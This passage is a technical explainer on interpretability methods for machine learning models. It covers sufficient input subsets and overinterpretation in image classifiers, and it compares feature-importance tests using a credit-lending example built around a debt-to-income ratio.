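The search has three parts. BackSelect starts with the complete input, tries masking each feature, and permanently masks the one whose removal lowers the score least. It repeats this until every feature is masked, and records the order. FindSIS then starts from the fully masked input and restores features in reverse order until the score reaches τ. The restored features are the first sufficient subset. SIScollection masks that subset, runs BackSelect and FindSIS again on the remaining features, and continues until the features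 left can no longer bring the score to τ.

BackSelect keeps removing features after the score drops below the threshold because the score may recover as more are removed. It starts from the full input because some features matter only in combination. Adding debt alone or income alone to an empty input might barely change the score, so a search that started there could miss both.

Carter and colleagues prove that masking any single feature of a subset brings the score below τ, and that no smaller set among those BackSelect tried was sufficient (Proposition 1). This is weaker than the criterion it approximates, since removing two features at once might still leave enough, and a smaller sufficient set may exist that BackSelect never tried. They also prove that masking the whole collection of subsets brings the score below τ, so the leftover features alone can't support the decision (Proposition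 2).

If the fully masked input already reaches the threshold, the method returns nothing. If a lender masks values by replacing them with averages, and its model accepts the average applicant, the method can explain refusals but not ordinary acceptances.

### A refusal that rests on the broker code

Suppose the lender trains a logistic regression on equal numbers of defaulters and repayers. The scores are then higher than real default rates, so the lender sets its cutoff at 0.9 instead of 0.15. A score of 0.9 is 2.20 on the log-odds scale, where the model adds up each column's contribution. The lender has shifted each column so that its average is zero, and an average applicant scores 0.5.

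An applicant from broker 17 has a somewhat high debt-to-income ratio and a few late payments. The ratio adds 0.8 to the log-odds, the late payments add 0.6, and the broker code adds 2.5.

| Unmasked columns | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, late payments, broker | 3.9 | 0.980 |
| Ratio, broker | 3.3 | 0.964 |
| Late payments, broker | 3.1 | 0.957 |
| Ratio, late payments | 1.4 | 0.802 |
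| Broker | 2.5 | 0.924 |
| Ratio | 0.8 | 0.690 |
| None | 0 | 0.500 |

BackSelect masks the late payments first, because the score then falls only to 0.964. It masks the ratio next, which lowers the score to 0.924, and the broker code last. FindSIS then restores the broker code and stops, because the score of 0.924 is above the cutoff, so the broker code is a sufficient subset. SIScollection masks the broker code and scores the two credit variables together, but they reach only 0.80, so the search ends. The applicant's finances alone would not have led to a refusal.

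The answer depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.8, the ratio and late payments would form a second sufficient subset, so the refusal would have a sensible basis in addition to the broker code. With a cutoff of 0.95, the broker code alone would no longer be enough, and the method would return it together with the ratio. The lender should therefore use the cutoff it applies in practice.

Carter and colleagues show that the search meets all three criteria exactly for a model like this one, which adds up a contribution from each column. The lender could also read the answer from those contributions, so the search is more useful for models in which columns interact, such as large collections of decision trees.

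There is some evidence that the method finds the right features, from a task where researchers already knew them. Carter and colleagues trained networks on 422 datasets to predict whether certain proteins bind to a stretch of DNA. The subsets matched the known binding patterns more closely than the results of the other explanation methods they tried.

Grouping the subsets from many inputs can also show how models differ. In one comparison, two networks performed similarly at predicting how highly reviewers rated a beer's aroma. One often relied on general praise such as "very nice", while the other relied more on combinations of words that described the smell. A lender could similarly count how many of last year's refusals have the broker code as a sufficient subset.

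### A faster search for large images

To find each subset, BackSelect calls the model *p* times in the first round, *p* − 1 times in the next, and so on. The total is *p*(*p* + 1)/2 calls, which grows roughly as *p*². That is six calls for the three credit columns and 20,100 for a table with 200 columns. A 299 by 299 image has 89,401 pixels and would need about 4 billion calls.

In the overinterpretation study, Carter and colleagues therefore introduced Batched Gradient SIS. It gives each pixel a mask value *M*, which is 0 if the pixel is visible and 1 if it is hidden, and calculates the gradient

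$$\nabla_M f\big(x \odot (1 - M)\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its own factor. The gradient estimates, for every pixel at once, how the confidence would change if the mask started to cover it. The algorithm hides the *k* pixels with the highest values, which it expects to be the least useful, and recalculates. One subset then takes about *p*/*k* gradient calls. Carter and colleagues used *k* = 100, so an image needed about 900 calls instead of 4 billion.

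In the lending example, the gradient for each column is the negative of its contribution times a common factor, so this shortcut would produce the same order as BackSelect. In a deep network, the gradient estimates the effect of a slight change, so it can be wrong about the effect of hiding 100 pixels completely. The algorithm checks every final subset against the threshold, so each subset is sufficient, but it may contain pixels that aren't needed.

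### The founding experiment

Carter and colleagues used two standard collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and birds, and ImageNet has larger images in 1,000 classes. For CIFAR-10, they trained five copies each of ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16. All three are convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in images.

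On CIFAR-10 images that these networks classified with at least 99% confidence, the average sufficient subset at the same threshold covered less than 5% of the image. Carter and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pixels in each image, about 51, that BackSelect masked last. They tested the original networks on these pixels and also trained new networks on them alone. For comparison, they kept a random 5% of the pixels.

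| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Full | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Full | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The original networks were almost as accurate on the selected pixels as on full images, and slightly more confident on average. Some of this agreement is expected because BackSelect chooses pixels that preserve the network's answer, whether right or wrong, but it is surprising that 51 pixels are enough to do so.

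Four people tried to classify 100 of the reduced images. They got 19.2% right with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%, compared with roughly 94% for people who see full images. Guessing would give 10%. Four people is a small sample. They also had no practice on masked images, so it is fairer to compare them with the original networks, which had no practice either, than with networks trained on the reduced images. Even so, the gap between 19% and more than 90% is probably too large to be explained by lack of practice.

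At every confidence threshold that Carter and colleagues tried, misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones. This was true even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images, which would normally mean that they needed more pixels to reach the threshold. The researchers also found larger subsets when they hid random pixels during training or averaged several networks, so both methods might reduce overinterpretation.

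On ImageNet, a network called Inception v3 needed on average 9% of an image's pixels to stay at least 90% confident. In an image of a pizza, these pixels were mainly on the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues trained new copies of Inception v3 on a selected 10% of each image's pixels. The copies reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the original network on full images.

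The comparison with random pixels makes the ImageNet result less striking. Copies trained on a random 10% of each image's pixels reached 64.5% accuracy. Their top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the model's five best guesses, was 85.4%, slightly higher than the 83.7% for copies trained on selected pixels. A random tenth of a large photograph is still almost 9,000 pixels spread over the whole scene, and may show much of it. The human test covered only CIFAR-10, so the evidence that the remaining pixels mean nothing to a person is much stronger there.

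### Masked inputs are unlike the training data

A photograph with 95% of its pixels blanked out looks unlike any image in CIFAR-10, so a network's confidence in it may show how the network reacts to strange inputs rather than what it uses to classify ordinary ones. An earlier experiment with text gives this objection some support.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes input reduction, which repeatedly deletes an unimportant word from a language model's input as long as the answer stays the same. Unlike SIS, it removes words entirely and sets no confidence threshold. One model read a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same correct answer when the question was reduced to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

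Feng and colleagues tested three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about an image, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They shortened only the question or the second sentence, to an average of 2.3 words for both kinds of question and 1.5 words for the second sentence. People did far worse on the shortened versions. Their score on the paragraph questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76% to 41%. When they chose between a reduced input and one with words deleted at random, they picked each about equally often on most tasks.

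Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Models are never trained to be unsure about fragments, so their confidence on them is unreliable. To test a remedy, the researchers trained the models further to give uncertain answers on reduced inputs. The average length of a reduced question about a paragraph rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, while accuracy on normal questions hardly changed (77.4% before, 78.0% after). The models evidently didn't need to be confident about meaningless fragments to answer complete questions.

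Carter and colleagues have two replies. First, they adjusted their networks so that confidence matched how often the answers were right, and ResNet18's average subset grew only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image. But they made this adjustment using full images, so it doesn't show that the confidence is accurate on masked ones. The better reply comes from the networks they trained on remnants. Masked images are the normal input for these networks, which still reached about the same accuracy on new remnants. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns and that the networks' answers are not just a reaction to odd inputs.

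Another approach is to train a stand-in model on inputs with random parts missing. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes one such method, Eval-X, which hides each pixel with 50% probability during training. Masked inputs resemble the stand-in's training data, but the stand-in may rely on different features from the model under investigation.

The problem also arises in tables, where masking can create impossible rows. Suppose an applicant has a debt of 10,000, an income of 50,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.2. If the lender masks only the debt, replacing it with the average of 30,000, the row will combine a debt of 30,000 and an income of 50,000 with a ratio of 0.2. The training data contains no such row. The lender can avoid this by masking debt, income and ratio together, but then it can't tell which of the three the model used.

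### The choice of pixels can give away the answer

Training on remnants deals with the unfamiliarity of masked images, but the mask itself can leak the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. If a method blanks out the object, a newly trained model can get every answer right from which side is blank.

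They separate the leak from the information in the pixels. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask and *x*′ the image after filling in the masked pixels. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The left side is everything a newly trained model could learn about the class from the filled image. On the right, *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) is what the pixel values add for someone who already knows the mask, and *I*(*C*; *M*) is what the mask reveals on its own. The subtracted term is what the mask would still add for someone who can see the filled image. If every masked pixel has the same grey value, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the subtracted term is zero and the leak counts in full.

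To measure how much a mask reveals about an image's class, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. Their masks came from methods that score the importance of each pixel, so the figure does not apply directly to SIS. But SIS masks could leak the class too, because Carter and colleagues also fill masked pixels with a single value, and BackSelect chooses the pixels in each test image to support the class that the original network predicted.

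Some of Carter and colleagues' results suggest that networks trained on pixels selected by another network may have learned to recover that network's answer from which pixels it selected. When they trained ResNet18 on pixels that ResNet20 had selected, it reached 92.5% accuracy, the same as ResNet20 on full images. When they trained ResNet20 on ResNet18's pixels, it reached 94.9%, well above its usual 92.5% and close to ResNet18's 95.2%. In all six such pairings, the accuracy was close to that of the network that had selected the pixels. Carter and colleagues interpret the same results as evidence that the pixels contain signals any architecture can use. Training a network on the positions of the pixels without their colours would help to decide between these explanations.

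Random pixels can't leak the class in this way, because their selection doesn't depend on the image. The accuracy they give, about 50% on CIFAR-10 and 64.5% on ImageNet with Inception v3, is therefore a minimum measure of the real information in sparse images. The additional accuracy from selected pixels could come from their content, the selection or both.

Rong and colleagues propose making the mask harder to detect by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They ranked importance methods in two ways, removing the most important pixels first or the least important first. The two rankings were unrelated when missing pixels were filled with a constant (a correlation of −0.01), but the correlation rose to 0.61 with the new fill. The fix is incomplete, though, as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that smoothing the importance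 scores, without running the model again, still changed the results of the improved test in most comparisons.

The leak affects only conclusions drawn from the newly trained networks. The original networks were never trained on masks, yet they made confident predictions from pixels that people could not interpret, which meets the definition of overinterpretation. It is still uncertain whether those pixels hold a pattern of the dataset, and how much the networks depend on them when the rest of the image is visible.

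### A replication on program code

*Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* repeated the experiment on models that search for code, summarise it or detect duplicate bug reports. The researchers trained the models on text with 15%, 40% or 80% hidden, or on a small part selected by SIS. They report that performance usually stayed within 10% of the original.

| Model and task | Measure | Nothing hidden | 80% hidden |
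|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, searching for Python code | Overall score | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| DeepCS, code search | Success within five results | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Transformer, code summaries | BLEU | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| CODE-NN, code summaries | BLEU | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| HINDBR, duplicate bug reports | Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| DWEN, duplicate bug reports | Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 |

BLEU measures how closely a summary matches one that a person wrote. The results are more mixed than the researchers suggest. CodeBERT and the transformer hardly changed, but DeepCS lost 13 percentage points on the measure shown here. CODE-NN lost only 0.07 points, but that was more than a quarter of its original score.

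The study also tested GPT, BERT and XLNet, three general language models that learn from a large body of text before training on a particular task. BERT does this by predicting hidden words. Getting a good model even with 80% of the words hidden at that stage shows that the model can learn from incomplete text, not that it later makes decisions from meaningless fragments.

The SIS results are more relevant to the question. For the search query "Read a text file line by line", the selected part consisted of "red" and "lin". Models trained on such remnants performed almost as well as the originals, but here too the selection may have given away part of the answer. The evidence that people can't understand the remnants is a survey of five developers, none of whom could find the right code for the masked query "L the ON". But "red" and "lin" seem easier to understand than that query, because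 they resemble "read" and "line".

### Different searches find different subsets

An input can have several sufficient subsets, and the search reports only some of them. With a cutoff of 0.95, the lender's applicant has two of the same size. One contains the broker code and the ratio, and the other contains the broker code and the late payments. BackSelect finds the first. SIScollection can't report the second, because its subsets can't overlap and the first already includes the broker code.

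Which pixels BackSelect keeps in an image can depend on trivial details of the search. For ResNet20, the kept pixels were concentrated along the bottom border of CIFAR-10 images. Carter and colleagues suspected that this came from how the software chose between pixels whose removal had the same effect. When they added tiny random noise to break these ties and repeated the search on 1,000 images, the kept pixels were mostly near the centre.

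Batched Gradient SIS also found subsets near the edges on CIFAR-10, even for ResNet18, where the original search had not. This matters for ImageNet because Carter and colleagues used only the gradient search there, and concluded from the concentration of subsets along the borders that the model relies heavily on backgrounds. They reply that every subset passes the threshold, so it is valid whichever algorithm found it. That supports the claim that border pixels are sufficient, but doesn't show that the model relies more on them than on the centre.

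Separately trained networks also respond to different subsets. One copy of ResNet18 classified the 5% subsets found for it with 94.8% accuracy. A second copy, which differed only in its random starting weights, reached 25.8% on the same subsets, while ResNet20 reached 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%. A lender that retrains its model every quarter should repeat the search each time, because last quarter's subsets may not lead the new model to the same predictions.

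Unlike the CIFAR-10 subsets, reduced sentences usually transferred between models. When Feng and colleagues fed 150 of them to a model with a different architecture, it gave the same answer as the original model 81.3% of the time. Agreement is more likely with three possible answers than with CIFAR-10's ten, but chance would still produce far less. One possible reason for the transfer is that the sentences contain clues to the answer that both models had learned, whereas much of what a CIFAR-10 subset preserves is specific to one network.

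### Sufficiency tests on newer architectures

Most of the networks in the original experiment were convolutional. Carter and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They showed an example subset from it that again looked like nonsense. More thorough tests of transformers, published in 2026, produced subsets that people can recognise.

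In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) adjusted a mask over the whole image instead of removing pixels one by one. They optimized the mask to preserve the model's output while keeping the mask small. They then kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest with Rong and colleagues' method. Two vision transformers gave the original class average probabilities of 74% and 76%, compared with 56% and 59% for the best competing method.

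The masks usually covered parts of the object, but this doesn't mean that transformers overinterpret less. The search requires a mask to work even after the image is cropped, rotated, blurred or recoloured, which would destroy most patterns made of scattered pixels. It also fills the hidden areas with blurred and distorted versions of the same image, so some information about the scene remains. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore describe their masks as sufficient only together with this filling. The masks for a transformer and a convolutional network overlapped by only about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for repeated searches on the same network.

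To avoid filling in pixels, *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) sets some of the signals near the model's final layer to zero and looks for a small group that preserves the predicted class. The search borrows a technique that programmers use to isolate the cause of a crash. It removes large groups first and divides them only when removal changes the result. If two of eight signals are needed, it may discard four others in one step. With *M* signals, the search takes from about *M* log *M* to *M*² tests, or *M* tests if the signals don't interact.

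On 1,000 chest X-rays, 31% of the area this method highlighted lay within the regions radiologists had marked, compared with 25% for the best alternative. Zero represents absence more naturally inside a network than in a photograph, but a layer with almost all its signals at zero may still be unlike anything in training. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a lender couldn't use it on a model it rents from a supplier.

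*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) applied the same idea to language models, looking for the smallest set of internal components that reproduces a prediction when everything else at that point in the text is set to zero. It covered 18 models with up to seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In two of the largest, two components were typically enough, about three millionths of the model. Random sets of the same size never worked, so the result isn't just due to deleting all competing signals. The method shows which part of the model is sufficient, but a person would still have to work out which words in the input led to the prediction. Sufficient sets are also rarely unique, so *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a system to find a family of them.

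The work closest to lending uses neural additive models, which apply a small neural network to each column and add up the results, much as the lender's logistic regression adds up its contributions. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test than replacing the other columns with a single masked value. It counts a set of columns as sufficient only if the decision stays the same whatever values the other columns take within a chosen range. In an example from a home-equity loan dataset, one column seems to determine the decision by itself, but small changes in either of two others can reverse it.

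Bassan and colleagues' algorithm also guarantees the smallest possible set, which SIS does not. It calculates how far each column could push the total towards the opposite decision, sorts the columns by that amount, and then finds the shortest list of columns that it must hold fixed. After the sorting, the number of checks grows only logarithmically with the number of columns.

The stricter requirement changes the answer for broker 17's applicant. Suppose an excellent ratio contributes −0.7 to the log-odds and a spotless payment record contributes −0.5. With the broker code included, the log-odds would then total 1.3, which gives a score of 0.79, below the cutoff of 0.9. An applicant from broker 17 with strong enough finances could therefore get a loan, even though the broker code is enough to refuse someone whose finances are average.

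## Testing whether a model uses an engineered feature

SIS starts from a decision and finds columns that are enough to produce it. A lender that has built a debt-to-income ratio usually starts from the column instead, and wants to know whether the model uses it. "Uses" can refer to three different questions:

- Does this trained model read the column, so that changing the value can change the score?
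- Does the column add information about default that the other columns lack?
- Would a new model, trained without the column, predict default less well?

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define three ways a column can be unimportant. A model does not use a column if its output for every possible input can be computed from the other columns alone. This depends only on the model. A column adds no information if the outcome is independent of it given the other columns, which depends only on the data. A column is unnecessary for prediction if the best model of a given type has the same average loss with and without it, which depends on both the data and the type of model. Raskutti and colleagues warn against treating methods that address different questions as interchangeable.

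### One test for each question

All three tests remove a column's information in some way and measure how much the loss rises. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) give the formulas in *xplainfi*, a software package for such tests. Here *X*ⱼ is the column, *X*₋ⱼ the other columns, *Y* the outcome, *f̂* the trained model and *L* its loss.

Permutation importance keeps the trained model and shuffles the column across rows, so that each applicant gets some other applicant's value:

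$$\text{PFI}_j = E\big[L(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - E\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big]$$

The natural test of whether the model uses the column is to shuffle its values and measure the change in the model's performance. This test can miss some use of the column, because shuffling may improve predictions on some rows and worsen them on others, and the effects can cancel out. To find out only whether the model uses the column, the lender should compare the predictions before and after shuffling and ignore the outcomes.

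Conditional importance uses the same formula, but draws the new value $\tilde X_j$ from applicants who match on the other columns. An applicant with a large debt and a small income therefore gets a ratio that such applicants have. This test measures the effect of the part of the column that the other columns can't predict, so it addresses whether the column adds information. It runs on the trained model, so it detects added information only if that model uses it.

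Drop-and-retrain, which researchers often call leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, trains a second model without the column and compares the two:

$$\text{LOCO}_j = E\big[L(Y, \hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - E\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big]$$

The last two questions have the same answer in an ideal case. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) shows that LOCO equals half the conditional importance if both models are the best possible ones and the loss is squared error. Real models fall short of that ideal in different ways. Conditional importance requires a model of the column given the other columns, while LOCO requires a new model of the outcome. According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), it is unclear which test is preferable in practice.

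### Why a ratio is a hard case

Suppose a lender has four equally common types of applicant, and the ratio alone determines how often they default:

| Debt | Income | Ratio | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40,000 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 0.5 | 20% |

The model receives all three columns but uses only the ratio, and it predicts the correct rates. Its average squared error, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0, is 0.0992. Forecasting 12% for everybody would give an error of 0.1056.

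When the lender shuffles the ratio, half the applicants get the wrong one and their predictions move by 16 percentage points. This adds 0.16², or 0.0256, to the error for each of them, so the average error rises by 0.0128 to 0.1120. The model is now worse than the constant forecast because it bases some predictions on wrong ratios, while the constant forecast uses no ratio at all. Shuffling also creates impossible applicants, such as one with a debt of 20,000, an income of 40,000 and a ratio of 0.1. The contradiction doesn't affect this model, which ignores debt and income, but a model that used all three columns would have to make predictions for rows unlike any in its training data.

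Conditional redrawing avoids impossible rows but finds nothing. Among applicants with a debt of 20,000 and an income of 40,000, the only possible ratio is 0.5, so every redraw returns the original value and the error doesn't change. *MCIR* (2026), which measures importance by conditional information, derives the general rule: a column gets exactly zero credit if it is a duplicate or any transformation of the columns it is compared with. The rule works in every direction. Debt is the ratio times income, and income is debt divided by the ratio, so each of the three columns scores zero even though the model relies entirely on debt burden. (The one exception is income among applicants with no debt, whose ratio is zero whatever they earn.)

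The effect of retraining without the ratio depends on the kind of model. A decision tree can separate the four types of applicant with three splits on debt and income, so it loses no accuracy. A linear regression can't rebuild the ratio from the raw amounts, so its lowest possible error rises by 0.0020 to 0.1012. It gives the applicant with a debt of 20,000 and an income of 40,000 a risk of 14% instead of 20%. With a cutoff of 15%, that applicant would now get the loan.

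| Test of the ratio | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| Shuffle it alone | 0.0128 |
| Redraw it given debt and income | 0 |
| Drop it and train a decision tree | 0 |
| Drop it and train a linear regression | 0.0020 |

All of these numbers are correct. As *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues, whether a change in importance due to correlation counts as a distortion depends on the purpose of the measure. A lender that wants to save the cost of maintaining the ratio should use the retraining result. That result is irrelevant to a lender that wants to know what its present model does, and the zero from conditional redrawing would badly mislead that lender.

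*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, a 2026 simulation study, measures a column's marginal importance by comparing a model that has only that column with a constant forecast. For the ratio, the error falls from 0.1056 to 0.0992. A column that does well on its own but scores zero on the conditional test is redundant, while one that scores zero on both tests may be useless.

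### A telescope with the same problem

Astronomers have a column much like the ratio. Pagliaro and La Barbera (2026), in *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*, describe models that look at flashes of light in the atmosphere and decide whether a gamma ray or an ordinary cosmic ray caused them. One engineered feature measures how dense the image of a flash is:

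$$\text{DENS} = \log_{10}\frac{\text{SIZE}}{\text{WIDTH} \times \text{LENGTH}}$$

SIZE is the total light in the image, and width and length are the dimensions of the ellipse fitted to it. The models also receive width, length and the logarithm of size, so DENS adds no new information.

Pagliaro and La Barbera trained three types of tree-based model on simulated flashes, using either one telescope or several, and retrained each without one feature at a time. They scored the models by a quality factor, which is the share of gamma rays kept divided by the square root of the share of background kept. The full models scored between 2.53 and 6.73. Removing DENS lowered the quality factor by at most about 0.3, and they conclude that its component columns can replace it. They also say that shuffling DENS would overstate its relevance, but this is true only if relevance means how much the score would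 fall after retraining without it. The results are preliminary.

The other inputs contain all the information in DENS, so even a loss of 0.3, if it is more than noise, shows that trees sometimes do better when the division is already done. The size of the loss also depends on the type of model. With several telescopes, removing the width of the image lowered the performance of a random forest by 1.44 points, but that of LightGBM, another tree-based method, by only 0.13. A lender should therefore retrain with the same software and settings that it uses for the real model.

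### Changing the ratio without creating impossible applicants

One remedy is to shuffle debt, income and ratio together, giving each applicant all three values from the same other person, so that the ratio always agrees with the amounts. In the example, this raises the error by 0.0128, the same as shuffling the ratio alone. The group should contain every column computed from debt or income, such as disposable income or total monthly repayments. Otherwise, the shuffled values will contradict the columns left out. The lender can also redraw the group conditional on the other columns, which shows what debt burden adds to columns such as late payments, or drop the group and retrain. In the example, dropping the group leaves only the constant forecast, so the error rises by 0.0064, half as much as with shuffling, as Du and colleagues' result implies.

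Shuffling the group shows that the model uses debt burden, but not how it does so. To find out how, the lender can change one raw value for a single applicant and recompute the ratio. The table below shows the results for the applicant with a debt of 20,000 and an income of 40,000. It compares a model that uses the ratio column, one that has learned to compute the ratio from debt and income, and the linear regression on raw amounts.

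| Change | Debt | Income | Ratio column | Reads the ratio column | Divides debt by income itself | Linear in raw amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| Ratio column only | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.1 | 4% | 20% | 14% |
| Less debt, ratio recomputed | 4,000 | 40,000 | 0.1 | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| Debt and income both times five | 100,000 | 200,000 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 21% |

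Reducing the debt and recomputing the ratio lowers the predicted risk in every model, so this change alone doesn't show which models use the ratio. Multiplying debt and income by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so a model whose prediction still changes is using the amounts in some other way. Overwriting only the ratio column shows whether the model uses that column. This creates an impossible applicant, whose ratio doesn't match their debt and income. That is acceptable for finding out which inputs the model uses, but if it also uses the raw amounts, the size of the change in its prediction is a poor guide to its behavior on real applicants.

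### How correlated columns distort shuffling

Most columns in a business table are correlated without being exact functions of one another, and shuffling can mislead there too. For example, if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces rows that describe pregnant men. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) tested how such rows affect the results. They simulated ten columns with known effects on an outcome and gave the first two a correlation of 0.9. Columns 1 to 5 had equal effects, so a good test should rank them equally. With 2,000 rows, shuffling did so for a linear regression. For a random forest and a neural network, it ranked the two correlated columns above the other three, and often above a column whose effect was 20% larger.

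They trace the error to extrapolation. In a smaller experiment, only the first of two correlated columns affected the outcome, and a forest learned this correctly wherever it had data. Where it had none, because one value was high and the other low, its predictions depended on both columns. Shuffling gives many rows these unseen combinations, so the irrelevant column appears important. The forest does use that column, in the strict sense of Raskutti and colleagues, but only for combinations of values that no real applicant has.

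In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reran the ten-column simulation and calculated the correct conditional importance of each column. For the two correlated columns, this value falls from 0.167 without correlation to 0.033 with it, because each column can largely replace the other. In the forest, the importance measured by shuffling these columns rose instead.

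Their remedy restricts the shuffling in four steps:

1. Convert each column to normal scores, which replace each value by the point at the same rank on a bell curve.
2. Predict the column's score from the scores of the other columns.
3. Shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original units.

Restricted shuffling gives a column new values that stay within its observed range and mostly agree with the rest of the row. Borgonovo and colleagues tried it on 506 records of housing districts around Boston, with a linear regression that included products of pairs of columns. Under plain shuffling, the most important column was ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, with an importance of about 220. That is implausible, since predicting the average price for every district would give a squared error of only about 84. Under restricted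 shuffling, the importance of ZN fell to 0.72 and that of the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65. The columns for property tax and access to highways became the most important.

A random forest on the same data showed little inflation, even though forests were badly affected in the simulation. One likely reason is that a forest predicts averages of outcomes it has seen, so even an impossible row gets a plausible price. A regression with product terms can predict prices outside the range it was trained on. The size of the problem depends on both the model and the correlations, so the lender can't judge it from a correlation table alone.

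In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) test whether a given random forest's importance scores are reliable. They add a column of random numbers between 0 and 1 before training, then shuffle each column in turn and measure how far each altered row lies from the training rows the forest uses to predict it. If shuffling a real column produces larger distances than shuffling the random one, the forest is extrapolating and the importance score is suspect.

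In simulations with 500 rows and eight columns, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, the test gave p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002 for the correlated columns. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. The median p-value for the independent columns was well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between two columns that were completely dependent but uncorrelated. This matters for a ratio, which may have little correlation with income even though income helps determine it.

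The test fails when there are too many columns, because all distances become similar and even dependent columns look safe. Foote and Krizanc saw this when they increased the number of columns from 10 to 250, with 50 to 150 rows. They suggest first combining the columns into a few summary components, but the lender couldn't learn anything about its ratio from a component that mixes debt with twenty other variables. The test also only flags dependence. If it flagged the ratio, the lender's next step would be conditional importance, which gives zero.

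### Conditional tests assume that no column is an exact formula

Conditional importance needs a significance test, because a small positive value may be noise. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) compares two redraws of the same column, one based on the remaining columns and one based on those columns plus the outcome. If the column adds no information about the outcome beyond the remaining columns, knowing the outcome doesn't help predict the column, so both redraws follow the same distribution and neither tends to give the model a lower loss. If the column does add information, the redraw that used the outcome is closer to the column's real values and gives better predictions. A paired test on the losses then shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

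The comparison uses the model's training data, whereas many similar tests must set some data aside. In simulations with 300 rows and 50 columns, each repeated 50 times, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that their method detected noticeably more of the relevant columns than a test that split the data. They also used real breast cancer records, where nobody knows which columns are truly relevant, and added an artificial column that was correlated with the real ones but had no link to the diagnosis. The method found relevant columns while controlling how often it wrongly flagged the artificial one.

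The method relies on the standard assumption that no column is an exact function of the others. A debt-to-income ratio breaks this assumption on every row. There is then no single correct list of relevant columns, because the ratio could replace debt or income, and debt and income together could replace the ratio. If the software predicts the ratio perfectly, both redraws return the original value, leaving nothing to compare. If it uses a linear regression, which can't divide, the prediction errors reflect only that limitation, and shuffling them again produces impossible ratios.

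Borgonovo and colleagues' procedure has the same difficulty. If debt and income follow log-normal distributions, a common approximation, the normal score of the ratio is an exact weighted sum of the normal scores of debt and income. The ratio can then be predicted from them without error, so its measured importance is zero. A better way of redrawing values doesn't help when an exact formula links the columns, so the lender has to test the whole group or remove the duplicate columns first.

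### AICO, a significance test that masks one column

Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025), in *AICO*, avoid both retraining and redrawing, and they applied their test to credit data. It needs a trained model and a test set, and works as follows:

1. Choose a score that is higher for better predictions. For default, they use the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
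2. For each test row, replace the column with its training average. For a category, use the most common value other than the row's own.
3. Calculate how much better the model scores with the real value than with the masked one:

$$\Delta_i = S\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) - S\big(f(x_i^{\text{masked}}), y_i\big)$$

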